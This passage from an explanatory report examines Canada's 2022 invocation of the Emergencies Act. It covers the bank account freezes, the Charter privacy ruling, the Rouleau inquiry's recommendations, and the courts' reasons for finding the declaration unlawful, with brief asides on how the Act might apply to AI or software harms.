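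The RCMP supplied information to Cornell's financial institution but did not order it to freeze his accounts. The institution was responsible for deciding whether he was a designated person, and it froze the accounts. It then had to report what it held to the RCMP or CSIS, but the Order did not require it to tell Cornell. Angelina Mason, general counsel of the Canadian Bankers Association, confirmed to MPs that customers who did not know why their accounts were frozen would have to call the bank and ask, according to another transcript on openparliament.ca.

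The release of frozen accounts began on 21 February, as police were finishing the clearance of downtown Ottawa. At 12:23 p.m. an RCMP corporal e-mailed the firms that the force could not yet help them unfreeze accounts but expected to have something for them that afternoon. Fifty-one minutes later the same officer wrote that the RCMP "no longer believes" that the people and entities it had named were doing anything prohibited. This message too only gave the firms information. The Order was still in force, and banks were supposed to consider any other evidence they had against a customer.

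The bankers' association told a House of Commons committee that banks unfroze accounts quickly after this message. Some remained frozen because of separate court orders or proceedings. As far as Beaudoin knew when he swore his affidavit on 4 April, every account frozen under the Order was open again.

### How many accounts, and how much money?

Published figures differ, mostly because the RCMP was still counting when it released the first ones. NTD's *Canadian Police Freeze 206 Financial Products* (2022) reports the total a deputy commissioner gave at a 20 February news conference. The RCMP published an updated total the next day, and Beaudoin gave a later one in his affidavit.

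| Date of count | Accounts or other products frozen | People and entities named to firms | Bitcoin addresses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 206 | 56 | 253 |
| 21 February | 219 | 57 | 170 |
| 4 April | About 257 | About 57 | 170 |

The number of people and entities barely changed, but the number of accounts rose by about a quarter, probably because firms found or reported more products belonging to the same customers. Beaudoin noted that some people and entities had several accounts or services frozen, and 257 accounts for 57 names would average about 4.5 each. The true average may be lower, because firms could also freeze the accounts of customers the RCMP had not named.

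The number of bitcoin addresses fell, perhaps because the earlier figure counted many of them twice. Beaudoin attached three alerts that the RCMP had sent to virtual-currency firms, and the third repeats most of the addresses in the second.

The Western Standard, a conservative news site, gives an "official estimate" of $7.8 million in 267 accounts. The ten extra accounts could reflect a later count or a different definition of an account. Nearly half of the money may have been in one payment processor's account, which held $3.8 million when a financial institution froze it. Public Safety Canada declined to give further details, to spare the processor "unnecessary reputational damage". If the $7.8 million includes that account, the others held about $15,000 each on average.

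The bitcoin addresses had received funds linked to HonkHonkHodl, a crowdfunding campaign that raised 20.7 bitcoin, then worth between $1 million and $1.2 million. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022) record that an MP asked Beaudoin whether the cryptocurrency had come mainly from Canada or from abroad. He replied that his staff had looked into it but he did not have the answer with him.

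The RCMP told exchanges and similar firms to stop handling transactions involving these addresses and to report any that customers attempted. That could stop someone from selling bitcoin through a Canadian exchange, but people who controlled their own digital keys could still send the bitcoin to someone else. The addresses therefore don't belong in the count of frozen accounts.

### Spouses, insurance and the lack of an appeal

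The Economic Order made no exception for joint accounts, so a person who had stayed at home could lose access to household money because their spouse was protesting in Ottawa. Government lawyers argued that an exemption would have let protesters get around the Order through the other holder's access. That is a fair point, but cabinet could have limited the harm by letting the other holder withdraw a fixed amount for living expenses.

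In the inquiry's report, Commissioner Rouleau considered the freezing of assets "appropriate" but thought it unjust for someone to lose access to an account because of a spouse's participation, according to The Post Millennial's *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, report concludes*. He also wanted a clearer way for people to get their accounts back once they had complied.

The Economic Order contained no procedure for challenging a freeze. A customer could ask the bank to reconsider, but the bank had immunity and, if it was relying on an RCMP report, little reason to believe the customer over the police. According to meeting minutes disclosed by the inquiry and cited by the Western Standard, officials discussed a plan for people to report to the police before going to their bank to have an account unfrozen. The government never put the plan into effect.

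Rouleau was more critical of the power to suspend vehicle insurance. The Order exempted most existing insurance policies, but not those on vehicles at a prohibited assembly. The broadcaster Golden West reports that he found this measure counterproductive and potentially dangerous, although he judged most of the emergency measures reasonable. The government wanted drivers to take their trucks home, which they could not legally do without insurance. Beaudoin says the RCMP gave insurers no information, so that drivers would be fully insured when they removed their vehicles.

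### The privacy ruling

Section 8 of the Charter protects everyone "against unreasonable search or seizure". The Federal Court ruled in 2024 that the Economic Order violated it by freezing accounts and by requiring or allowing the exchange of private information. In 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld only the finding about private information.

The Federal Court had reasoned that most people would call it a seizure if government action left them unable to use their own bank account. The appeal judges relied on a narrower legal meaning. Section 8 protects privacy, not the enjoyment of property, and under an earlier Supreme Court ruling, taking property counts as a seizure only if it also affects privacy in the course of a criminal or administrative investigation. Freezing an account did not in itself reveal anything about the customer.

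The challengers replied that the freezes could not be separated from criminal investigation, because only people who had broken the Regulations were designated persons. The judges did not accept this argument about the freezes, but gave it considerable weight when assessing the exchange of information.

The government conceded that sections 5 and 6 authorised searches. It argued that the searches were reasonable, and that the courts should not apply the strict standards of criminal law, because the purpose was to discourage people from joining the blockades. The court acknowledged that this may have been the main purpose. But the information that banks had to hand over could be evidence of an offence punishable by five years in prison, and the Order did not limit what police could do with it. The Department of Justice's own guide confirmed that the RCMP could keep using the information after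 the Order ended, and that neither instrument prohibited its use in other investigations, though it warned that such use would need care under section 8.

Because the searches required no warrant, the government had to show that they were reasonable. The judges found several faults:

- Nobody independent had to approve a disclosure in advance, and customers did not have to receive any notice.
- A bank needed only "reason to believe" that property belonged to a designated person, which the court considered a low standard.
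- Banks had no reliable way to identify these people. The RCMP advised them to "leverage the news", and they were also to draw on social media and other public information.
- People had no means of contesting their status or the transfer of their information.

The court called the suggestion to rely on news and social media "troubling in the extreme". It concluded that the Order had effectively made banks agents of the RCMP, so the government could not treat the searches as a private matter between a bank and its customer.

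The government defended the Order mainly on grounds of urgency. It also argued that "reason to believe" was an objective standard, that the Order had to apply nationwide because the protesters and their money came from across the country, and that sharing information helped firms impose freezes and lift them promptly. The last claim has some support, since the RCMP's e-mail of 21 February prompted banks to release accounts.

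Urgency is a better defence of section 6 than of section 5. Banks needed names from the police to freeze the right accounts quickly, but they did not need to send the police details of customers' transactions. The court considered this transfer, made without a warrant or other prior approval, the most serious defect. It suggested barring police from using the information to prosecute people under the emergency measures, or requiring a court's permission first. It also suggested better sources for banks, a higher standard of suspicion, prior authorisation and a way to challenge mistakes. Some of these safeguards would have taken time to arrange, but the government could have banned the use of the information in such prosecutions by adding a sentence to the Order.

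The ruling does not approve account freezes in general. Both courts found Cabinet's declaration unlawful, which left the whole Order without a legal basis. The appeal court also did not decide whether freezing accounts without a hearing violates the Canadian Bill of Rights, an ordinary statute from 1960 that, unlike section 8, protects property. Cornell and Gircys, whose accounts were frozen, did not raise the question. The nurse Kristen Nagle and her organisation did, but they had no frozen accounts and no standing to sue. Saskatchewan made a similar argument, but as an intervener it could not add new issues to the case. A future challenger with a frozen account could ask a court to decide the question.

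### Did the orders end the protests?

Most of the border blockades were over, or nearly over, before the orders could have had much effect. Cabinet made the orders on 15 February, and only the blockade at Emerson lasted beyond that day. In South Surrey, British Columbia, police had arrested 16 people by 14 February. Account freezes can therefore explain little of what happened at the border, although the proclamation on 14 February may have persuaded a few people to leave.

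The orders had a better chance of making a difference in Ottawa. Of the roughly 500 vehicles there on 14 February, police removed only 115 in the operation in which they also made the 196 arrests. If these figures are comparable, well over 300 vehicles left without police removing them, so something persuaded many drivers to go.

Beaudoin testified that the financial measures encouraged many people to leave peacefully and reduced the risk of a violent end. After the clearance, the RCMP asked some protesters whether they intended to return, and some said they would not because they did not want their accounts frozen. This is the most direct evidence that the measures worked. But Beaudoin did not say how many people gave that answer, and he had designed the process he was defending in court.

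The drivers had other reasons to leave. They could see the police operation coming, and anyone who stayed risked being arrested and losing a truck. The RCMP had given financial firms only about 57 names, so for most drivers a freeze can only have been a threat. No study separates the effect of that threat from that of the police operation.

The additional police were probably decisive. Ottawa had been so short of officers that on 7 February police asked for 1,800 more. Clearing the remaining protesters required officers to arrest them and trucks to tow their vehicles. The Regulations made it easier to get the trucks and to keep people out of the area, but police could already lay charges under the Criminal Code. The freezes may well have made the police operation shorter and calmer, but they probably could not have cleared the streets without it.

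## What did the public inquiry conclude?

Commissioner Paul Rouleau concluded that cabinet had met the legal test for declaring a public order emergency. He also thought that better policing and more cooperation between governments would probably have prevented the emergency, and he recommended that the key definition in the Emergencies Act no longer come from the CSIS Act.

Section 63 of the Act sets the general subject of the inquiry, but cabinet writes the detailed terms of reference. In April 2022 cabinet gave Rouleau five subjects: the convoy's goals and leaders, its funding, misinformation, the effects of the blockades and the work of the police. The list did not include cabinet's own decision to invoke the Act. In *The Rouleau Commission's recommendations* (2023), the law professor Ryan Alford criticised the mandate, noting that civil libertarians had expected the wording of section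 63 to define it. Rouleau examined the decision anyway, and Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada Response to the Public Order Emergency Commission Recommendations* later described the basis for the decision as part of his mandate.

The inquiry was large given its 300-day deadline. The Public Order Emergency Commission collected more than 85,000 documents, of which the parties saw about 28,000, and interviewed 139 people. It heard 76 witnesses over 31 days, including the Prime Minister and seven other ministers, and spent another five days discussing policy with 50 experts. The English version of its report is 2,085 pages long.

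Rouleau's findings do not bind the courts. A Canadian commission of inquiry finds facts, gives opinions and makes recommendations, but it cannot strike down an order, award compensation or convict anyone. His conclusion that cabinet had satisfied the Act was an experienced judge's opinion, and a court could decide otherwise. The government showed the inquiry much of the information that had gone to ministers, but withheld its legal advice as privileged. Rouleau therefore had to decide, without knowing how the ministers' lawyers had explained the test, whether ministers reasonably believed they had met it.

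### An emergency that better policing might have prevented

Ottawa's police expected most of the convoy to leave after the first weekend. Intelligence reports from the Ontario Provincial Police had warned that some protesters meant to stay, but the city's force did not prepare for that and let trucks park in the streets around Parliament. Turmoil among its senior officers then delayed a plan for clearing the trucks. Rouleau criticised the chief, Peter Sloly, but thought others had exaggerated Sloly's mistakes to a degree that suggested scapegoating.

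Rouleau also described a failure of federalism. Federal and city officials wanted Ontario to join three-way meetings about the occupation of Ottawa, but the province declined, and he found its reluctance troubling. Premier Doug Ford and Sylvia Jones, the province's solicitor general during the protests, did not testify at the hearings because they successfully claimed parliamentary privilege against a summons. Rouleau criticized the Prime Minister too for describing the protesters as a "fringe minority", which he thought had hardened their resolve.

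His 56 recommendations reflect this diagnosis. Twenty-seven concern policing and 22 concern the Emergencies Act. Several of the policing recommendations address who takes command when a protest is too large for one city's police force to handle, and how that force requests officers from others.

The diagnosis is hard to reconcile with the last-resort clause, since it suggests that police already had many of the powers they needed and used them badly. Rouleau's conclusion makes sense only if cabinet was entitled to deal with the situation as it stood on 14 February, regardless of who had let it develop. That seems right for an emergency law, since residents need protection whether or not officials were at fault. Rouleau's findings concern protests, but by the same reasoning, a government that had neglected to pass an AI law would not lose the use of the Act in a crisis for that reason alone.

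### Why Rouleau found the threshold met

Rouleau asked whether cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe, when it made the decision, that Canada was facing a national emergency. That test is easier to meet than whether Canada was in fact facing one. He wrote that "the very high threshold for invocation was met". He considered together the weapons at Coutts, other evidence of threats and extremism, and the spread of the protests across the country. He thought ministers could reasonably fear that the situation was getting worse and might become dangerous and unmanageable.

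CSIS's contrary view did not change the commissioner's conclusion. Like the government, he thought the agency and cabinet use the same definition for different purposes. Cabinet can also draw on information from the police, other departments and the provinces. Ministers could therefore weigh CSIS's assessment without being bound by it.

This reasoning depends on how good the other information was, and Rouleau had doubts about that. He wrote that he had reached his conclusion "with reluctance". In a public statement quoted in CPAC's *The Commission's Report*, he said "I do not consider the factual basis for it to be overwhelming" and accepted that reasonable and informed people could disagree with him. The finding is consistent with those doubts, because evidence can give someone reasonable grounds for a belief that others could reasonably reject. But the doubts make the report weaker support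 for the government than its headline conclusion suggests. The introduction to the government's 2024 response repeats the conclusion without mentioning his reluctance.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Rouleau Report* argues that the evidence supports Rouleau's reluctance better than his conclusion that the legal threshold was met. That verdict is unsurprising from a campaign group that fought pandemic restrictions in court, but its point about the legal test is reasonable. By Rouleau's own account, every condition had to be met, so strong evidence of disruption could not make up for weak evidence of serious violence, however alarming ministers found the overall situation.

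### Removing the CSIS definition

Recommendation 31 would remove the CSIS Act's definition of "threats to the security of Canada" from the Emergencies Act. Rouleau objected that this definition "accords outsized importance to CSIS' determination", as quoted by The Hub, a Canadian commentary site. He also thought it could cause controversy and misunderstanding, as it already had.

Commissioner Rouleau did not propose a definition to replace the one the Act borrows from the CSIS Act. Recommendation 32 calls for an in-depth review of Part II of the Act, which covers public order emergencies. Parliament could not sensibly just delete the cross-reference, because section 16 would still require an emergency to arise from "threats to the security of Canada" without defining the phrase. Cabinet would have to guess what it meant, and judges would decide its meaning after the event.

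Kent Roach, a law professor at the University of Toronto, also favoured separating the two statutes. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, he told the parliamentary review committee that the Act did not serve its purpose and that he would "decouple" the definition of an emergency from threats to the security of Canada.

The critic in The Hub thought the recommendation undermined Rouleau's finding. The article argues that Parliament borrowed the definition to set a stringent test, and that none of the agencies with direct knowledge of the situation testified to a threat to national security. The recommendation raises the question of why the test needed to be removed if cabinet had met it.

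A judge can find that a definition was satisfied and still think it a poor one, especially after hearings in which witnesses disagreed about what it meant. But the recommendation does suggest that the 1984 wording was an awkward fit for the events of 2022. Rouleau had to explain why an agency's conclusion under that wording did not decide the matter, and he would not have needed to if the definition had been written for cabinet.

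Replacing the CSIS Act's definition could matter more for AI than for the convoy. Most of the activities in that definition involve people acting with a purpose. If Parliament instead defined a public order emergency by the harm it causes, harm from software that nobody had directed to attack anything could more easily qualify. This is an inference from the current wording, and much would depend on how Parliament drafted the new definition.

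### Should economic harm count?

The *Review of the Exercise of Powers and the Performance of Duties* (2024), by Parliament's Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency, makes 21 recommendations. Recommendation 15, like Rouleau's Recommendation 31, is to remove the borrowed definition from the Emergencies Act. Recommendation 14 is to review the CSIS Act so that its definition is "adequate and consistent with the Emergencies Act". The two recommendations fit together oddly, since consistency would matter much less once the Emergencies Act no longer relied on the CSIS Act.

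Recommendation 16 could widen the Act further. In it, the committee asked the government to assess what part economic factors may play in determining that a "national emergency" exists, and to amend the Act accordingly. Section 3 defines that term, and the first branch of the definition now requires a serious danger to the lives, health or safety of Canadians. The committee did not say how much economic damage should be enough, or whether it should be enough by itself.

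The events of 2022 are the best argument for such a change, because the government's most solid evidence was the figures for lost trade, which counted only indirectly under the Act. A blocked border or a failed payment system can also do a country great harm before anyone is hurt.

But many lawful or largely peaceful activities also cause economic damage. A national rail strike can stop more freight than a bridge blockade, and the protests that closed railways across Canada in 2020 began in support of Wet'suwet'en hereditary chiefs who opposed a pipeline on their land. If economic damage alone could justify a declaration, governments would be tempted to use the Act against such strikes and protests. Parliament could reduce this risk by counting economic damage only when it threatens essential supplies or services. That would still cover most of the harm people fear from a long failure of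 the power grid or the banks.

The committee made no similar proposal about cyber attacks, and its list does not mention them. An attack on a payment system might still qualify indirectly if economic harm counted. Rouleau's proposed review of Part II could cover this question.

### What cabinet should have to write down

Several of the inquiry's recommendations respond to gaps in the record of the 2022 decision. The inquiry recommended that, before declaring a public order emergency that involves law enforcement measures, the federal government should ask the most affected police forces for their views, and officials should summarise those views in writing for the decision-makers (recommendations 25 and 26). In 2022, the RCMP commissioner's opinion may never have reached ministers.

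Recommendation 41 would amend the Act to require ministers, their political staff and public servants to create and keep a thorough written record of the process leading to a declaration. Under recommendation 42, the government would start collecting its documents as soon as it decided to declare an emergency, so that it could hand them over when the inquiry began or soon afterwards.

Recommendation 40 addresses the missing legal advice. When the government sets up an inquiry, it would have to deliver a full statement of the factual and legal basis for the declaration and the measures. The statement would include the justice minister's view on whether the declaration complied with the Act and whether the measures were necessary and consistent with the Charter. A future commissioner would then know the government's legal position, even if the underlying advice stayed privileged.

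In its reply, the government agreed that a thorough record "could facilitate" an inquiry's work, but suggested that the Section 58 Explanation and the report on consultations with the provinces might already serve as one. They are a poor substitute for the record Rouleau wanted, which would show how ministers had reached their decision, including the advice they received against it. The Section 58 Explanation sets out the reasons the government chose to give Parliament.

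The parliamentary committee said more bluntly that it wanted a record "to prevent revisionist testimony". It recommended that the government give the record to the review committee as soon as Parliament appoints one, so that members could read it during the emergency. It also wanted the justice minister to table a "Charter statement", explaining the effects on Charter rights, for every declaration and every order made under it. Ministers already do this for government bills.

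### What has happened to the reforms

Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa late to respond to Emergencies Act commission findings* (2024) reported that the government missed the one-year deadline for responding to Rouleau. The week before the response appeared, Dominic LeBlanc, the public safety minister, told the parliamentary committee that amendments to the Act and the CSIS definition were "complicated undertakings" and that the government would benefit from the committee's advice, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He released the response on 6 March 2024, the date of the Government of Canada's *Statement from Minister LeBlanc* (2024).

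On the definition, the government promised only to consider the outcome of the litigation and other factors before deciding whether to amend the Act. The Federal Court had ruled against the government six weeks earlier, so it had some reason to wait. On the wider review of Part II, it agreed the subject was important and said any amendments should leave governments able to act "effectively and rapidly". It rejected a proposal to consult the prospective commissioner on an inquiry's terms of reference, preferring to leave those to the government of the day. It also saw no need to add a duty to consult the territories, because federal law already counts them as provinces for this purpose.

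The government's firmest promise was to consult provinces, territories, Indigenous partners and others on all 22 recommendations about the Act. In committee notes dated July 2024, Public Safety Canada still wrote that the government "will" do this.

The parliamentary committee tabled its final report on 12 December 2024, more than two and a half years after the emergency ended. Parliament had set up the committee only after the government revoked the declaration, so it never supervised the emergency powers while they were in use. The committee recommended that Parliament appoint any future committee within 48 hours of a proclamation, and that the committee finish its work when the emergency ends. It also proposed that the Act be reviewed every ten years if it has not been used, and within a year of the inquiry's report if it has.

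Members of the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency disagreed about the use of the Act in 2022. In a dissent to the *DEDC Committee Report*, the Conservatives said they "fundamentally disagree" that the government had been justified in using it, though they supported some of the recommendations. The New Democrats' supplementary opinion supported the main report and its recommendations.

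A transcript on openparliament.ca shows that the committee asked the government for a comprehensive response. House rules allow 120 days for one, but on 23 March 2025, before the deadline, the Governor General dissolved Parliament for an election.

As of 26 May 2026, the consolidated Act still took the definition from the CSIS Act. An amending bill could be before Parliament by December 2026, but the Supreme Court may interpret the definition before Parliament decides whether to keep it.

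## Why did the courts rule the declaration unlawful?

The two courts that reviewed the declaration found that it failed two of the conditions in the Emergencies Act. Cabinet did not have reasonable grounds to believe that the protests involved a threat to the security of Canada, as the CSIS Act defines one, or that they amounted to a national emergency.

Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled first, on 23 January 2024 according to a notice from the Federal Court (2024), though later judges cite a version of his reasons dated 29 January. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling on 16 January 2026. Its three judges agreed with most of his reasoning, but they corrected him on how long cabinet must wait for the provinces and criticized one gap in the government's explanation more harshly than he had.

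### How much deference did cabinet deserve?

Canadian courts usually review government decisions for reasonableness, following an approach the Supreme Court set out in *Vavilov* (2019). The judge starts with the decision-maker's reasons and considers whether they are coherent and whether the facts and the law justify the result, rather than deciding the matter afresh. Under the stricter standard of correctness, which courts use mainly for constitutional questions, the judge can substitute a different answer.

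Saskatchewan, an intervener in the appeal, argued that the court should review cabinet's decision on the correctness standard. It reasoned that a cabinet that ignored the Act's conditions would also exceed Parliament's constitutional power over emergencies. The appeal judges declined to apply that standard because an intervener cannot change the issues in a case and neither side had challenged the Act itself. The remaining dispute was about how much freedom reasonableness review gave cabinet.

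According to the Federal Court, the government's lawyers argued that cabinet sits at the top of the executive, weighs broad policy questions and makes decisions that should be "very difficult to set aside". Both courts accepted this argument for only part of the decision. Under section 17, cabinet "may" declare an emergency, and whether to use that power is a political judgment that deserves a high degree of deference. But cabinet has the power only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the statutory conditions exist, and Mosley thought those conditions resembled the legal questions that courts ordinarily decide. Ministers may therefore decline to declare an emergency even when every condition is met, but they may not waive a condition because they think a declaration would be wise.

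The Act's history supports this division. In February 1988 Perrin Beatty, the minister sponsoring the bill, told a parliamentary committee that the words "reasonable grounds" would give people who thought a declaration frivolous "the ability to take us to court". The government relied on Commissioner Rouleau's remark, in his report, that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable people to disagree. The appeal judges replied that open-ended words do not give the government discretion over a question of evidence, and that the CSIS Act's definition had in any case narrowed the meaning of "threat".

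The distinction is sound, but it does not settle who interprets the conditions. Under *Vavilov*, courts should also respect a decision-maker's reasonable reading of the statute. Mosley relied on a passage in *Vavilov* that allows a judge to find that a provision has only one reasonable interpretation. That passage supports his view that "threats to the security of Canada" means the same thing in both statutes, because section 16 provides as much, but it is weaker support for his reading of "serious violence", which neither statute defines.

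Near the end of his reasons, in a passage the appeal judges quoted in full, Mosley admitted that he had at first leaned towards upholding the decision and that he sympathised with the ministers: "Had I been at their tables at that time, I may have agreed". He gave the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) and the Canadian Constitution Foundation, two of the challengers, much of the credit for changing his mind. He also acknowledged that he had the benefit of hindsight and a fuller record than cabinet had.

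The government treated this passage as proof that Mosley had put himself in cabinet's place. *Emergency! The Federal Court of Appeal and the Emergencies Act Decision* (2026), an administrative law newsletter that supports the outcome, also calls the passage "contestable". The appeal judges found it curious but harmless, because they were reviewing cabinet's decision for themselves and because a judge sitting among the ministers might simply have made the same mistake. Mosley's sympathy is harmless, since a person can think a declaration necessary and later learn that the law did not permit it. His remark about hindsight is more awkward, because reasonableness review should depend on what the decision-maker knew at the time.

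### What counts as serious violence?

To show a security threat, the government relied on activity (c) in the CSIS Act, which covers serious violence, or the threat of it, for a political, religious or ideological objective. Everyone agreed that the protesters had a political objective, so the dispute was over whether there was serious violence or a threat of it.

The appeal judges had another objection to the government's argument that the definition could be broader for cabinet than for CSIS. Nine other federal statutes, including the Citizenship Act and the Income Tax Act, use the same definition. If its meaning depended on the statute, there could be eleven versions of it.

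The government proposed that violence against people need only be more than minor to meet the threshold, and gave throwing tomatoes at politicians as an example of minor violence. Mosley required at least "bodily harm", but not danger to life. The Criminal Code defines bodily harm as a hurt or injury that interferes with a person's health or comfort and is more than "transient or trifling". The appeal judges agreed with Mosley, citing the Criminal Code's definition of terrorist activity and a 2005 Supreme Court ruling that defined serious bodily harm as substantial interference with a person's physical or psychological integrity, health or well-being.

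Bodily harm is a fairly low threshold that even a broken nose would meet. Requiring it probably did little to hurt the government's case, because the government could document so little violence of any kind outside Coutts. Mosley called the harassment of Ottawa residents "highly objectionable" but did not think it amounted to serious violence.

The ruling on property could matter more in future. Mosley accepted that serious violence against property could include the Criminal Code offences of destroying or damaging it. His example was damage to critical infrastructure that cuts off the energy needed to heat homes and run industries. He excluded the kind of economic disruption the border blockades had caused.

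On appeal, the government argued that making infrastructure unusable endangers people as much as breaking it does. The appeal judges called this interpretation unreasonable. They thought it could stifle protests in which people block pipelines, railway lines or nuclear plants to advance a cause, and they found no indication that Parliament had meant the definition to cover such economic disruption. They wrote that Parliament can revisit the definition if it is too narrow.

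The government's argument deserved a fuller answer. A hospital without electricity is in the same danger whether someone has blown up a transformer or switched it off. The fear of stifling protest is a good reason to exclude blockades, but a much weaker one to exclude a deliberate shutdown that puts lives at risk. The judges' conclusion was also narrower than some of their language. They held that serious violence against property does not include "purely economic consequences or speculative disruption of essential goods and services". They did not have to decide whether it includes a real and dangerous shutdown that leaves the equipment intact, because the protesters had not caused one. It therefore remains somewhat unclear whether software attacks count, since they can stop a power station without damaging it.

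### How much evidence did cabinet need?

Mosley described "reasonable grounds to believe" as a standard of probability rather than possibility. But much of the Section 58 Explanation described possibilities. Officials wrote that the convoy "could also lead to" more support for violent extremism, and that Canada's reputation as a place to invest "may be jeopardized". They also mentioned speculation by Michigan politicians about buying car parts from American suppliers. The appeal judges cited such passages as examples of vague or speculative language.

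The appeal judges agreed with the government that a court should decide only whether cabinet had acted reasonably in finding reasonable grounds to believe in a threat, not whether the threat actually existed. They did not require ministers to wait for violence to break out, and accepted that the danger of waiting could be a good reason to declare an emergency, once compelling and credible information gave cabinet grounds to believe there was a threat of the kind the CSIS Act describes. A well-documented plot could therefore be enough to justify a declaration.

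This makes their treatment of Coutts hard to follow. They called it the only clear instance of threats of serious violence, which seems to concede that activity (c) was present there. The definition sets no minimum number of plots, yet they found the evidence as a whole insufficient without quite explaining why one armed group was not enough. Mosley partly answered this by noting that the RCMP had dealt with the weapons under the Criminal Code. Section 16 may offer a better answer, because it requires that the emergency "arises from" the threats. Cabinet had declared an emergency over blockades across the country, and those blockades did not arise from 14 firearms in one Alberta village.

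The appeal judges also gave weight to CSIS's contrary assessment, and they called cabinet's decision to act before an alternative assessment was finished "another critical factor". Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) draws the general lesson that decision-makers may sometimes have a duty to seek more information, or at least risk having the failure to do so held against them. The post discloses that its author had helped lawyers for the Canadian Constitution Foundation. The lesson seems fair for a protest that had lasted more than two weeks, but it would be harder to apply to a crisis that developed in a few hours.

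The challengers could prove what cabinet had lacked only because the public inquiry had collected the documents. The inquiry could not rule on the declaration's legality, but it supplied some of the most damaging evidence used in court. Courts normally refuse evidence that was not before the decision-maker, but they make exceptions for general background and for material showing that the decision-maker had no evidence on some point. In January 2023 Mosley used these exceptions to admit the Clerk's memorandum, extracts from witnesses' testimony and papers on policing and CSIS's threat assessment. The government objected that the Governor in Council, which it considers the only legal decision-maker, had never seen many of these documents. The appeal judges rejected that objection and the claim that the Governor in Council was separate from cabinet.

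### A shortage of law or a shortage of police?

The government argued that the last-resort clause requires looking at federal law as a whole, not searching through every statute, and that a law is effective only if it would end the crisis safely and in time. The appeal judges accepted this, and the other side did not dispute it. The judges did not want the clause to become a "straitjacket". Mosley had also said that cabinet need not try every tool before using the Act.

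The government lost because it could not show that existing laws were inadequate. The appeal judges listed Criminal Code offences that police could have used, including assault, carrying weapons to a public meeting, intimidating people by blocking a highway and disobeying a court order. On the day of the declaration, an Ontario court ordered protesters to comply with city by-laws that let police ticket them and remove their vehicles.

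The judges concluded that Ottawa's police needed more officers, and neither the Regulations nor the Economic Order supplied any. Other laws offered ways to get them. Ontario could have deployed provincial police in the city. A 2009 Ontario statute allowed police forces in the province to appoint officers from other provinces at short notice. RCMP officers can enforce the Criminal Code anywhere in Canada, although they have long left this to the provincial police in provinces that have their own force.

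Mosley wrote that cabinet cannot use the Act "because it is convenient, or because it may work better" than other tools. The appeal judges agreed, though they acknowledged that the emergency orders had been helpful and effective. Evidence that the orders worked, such as trucks leaving Ottawa after the RCMP warned drivers about their bank accounts, is therefore not enough to meet the condition.

The courts' reasoning is less convincing on towing. Ontario had no legal power to compel tow-truck operators, and the Regulations filled that gap. Mosley thought it unclear why provincial legislation could not have dealt with the problem, and the appeal judges barely discussed it when they considered Ottawa. Ontario's legislature could perhaps have passed an amendment within days, but the federal government would have had a stronger argument if it had relied on this gap in the law instead of on overwhelmed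 police.

The two courts disagreed about whether the government had justified not using the army. Federal law lets cabinet authorise soldiers to help police when this is in the national interest and the matter cannot be dealt with effectively without them. Mosley accepted the ministers' redacted reason for rejecting this option as valid. The appeal judges counted the redaction against the government, because cabinet had to provide evidence that soldiers were unsuitable. The government has since called the suggestion of using the army extraordinary, arguing that soldiers would have intruded on people's rights far more than the emergency orders did. That is a reasonable objection, and a court should hesitate before treating troops as the milder option. But the judges objected mainly to the missing explanation, and did not find that soldiers would have been better.

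The courts were equally strict about the Criminal Code's provisions on riots and unlawful assemblies. The government's lawyers argued that these provisions help police break up a gathering in progress but do not prevent new ones. This argument is sensible, but it appears in neither the Section 58 Explanation nor the Clerk's memorandum. Under *Vavilov*, a government's lawyers cannot later supply better reasons for its decision. A cabinet's legal defence therefore depends heavily on the reasons officials record in the first days of an emergency, when they have the least time to do so.

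### Could the provinces cope?

The first branch of section 3, the only one the government relied on, also requires that the situation exceed "the capacity or authority of a province". The appeal judges read this strictly because the Act lets the federal cabinet make rules on matters that the constitution normally leaves to the provinces. The Act can do this because Parliament's power over "peace, order and good government" covers national emergencies. In a 1976 Supreme Court case about federal wage and price controls, Justice Jean Beetz compared using this power to a temporary amendment of the constitution by Parliament alone. Section 3 closely follows language that he and Justice Roland Ritchie used in that case, and the appeal judges inferred that Parliament wanted governments to use the power sparingly.

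Mosley thought the Act appeared to require the federal government to wait while provinces worked out whether they could cope, although he recognised that this might be unrealistic. The appeal judges disagreed, writing that it would be "manifestly irresponsible" for the federal government to sit idly by indefinitely. But they expected cabinet to respond to the premiers' objections, and neither the Clerk's memorandum nor the Section 58 Explanation did so.

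The government gave two arguments that the emergency exceeded provincial capacity, as section 3 requires. One relied on the section's reference to "a province", which might mean that the condition is met if the emergency crosses provincial borders, or if even one province cannot cope. The judges answered that the singular includes the plural in federal statutes, and that the French version of section 3 uses the plural. They added that no province can act outside its own territory, so on the government's reading every problem that crossed a border would satisfy the condition.

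The other reason was that Alberta and Manitoba had asked for federal help with their border blockades. The judges saw such requests as ordinary cooperation. In a 1987 working paper, the government had counted federal help as part of a province's capacity if that help needed no exceptional powers. Manitoba's request was also several days old by the time of the declaration, and both provinces then opposed using the Act.

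Mosley accepted that the situation in Ottawa was beyond Ontario's capacity, partly because the authorities could not compel tow-truck drivers to help, but he thought cabinet had overstated the problem by proclaiming an emergency "throughout Canada". A proclamation limited to Ontario, which supported using the Act, would have had a better chance of meeting this condition, but it would still have had to satisfy the last-resort clause and the CSIS Act's definition.

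The appeal judges also noted that section 3 refers to a province's capacity or authority to act, not its willingness, so the federal government may not declare an emergency merely because it dislikes how a province is responding. The government's complaint that this amounts to a provincial veto overstates the ruling, but the concern behind it is reasonable. If a province could end a dangerous situation but refused, its refusal would not satisfy the first branch of section 3, however many people were at risk. The judges answered that cabinet could still use the second branch, but only for a serious threat to Canada's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

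### The government's case before the Supreme Court

The government says both courts cited *Vavilov* and then ignored it. In its argument to the appeal court, the Attorney General of Canada (2024) accused Mosley of making his own findings and using them "as a yardstick" for cabinet's. In a March 2026 memorandum to the Supreme Court, the Attorney General of Canada extended the criticism to the appeal judges, arguing that they judged with hindsight, reversed the burden of proof and set a standard so high that it "neuters the Act".

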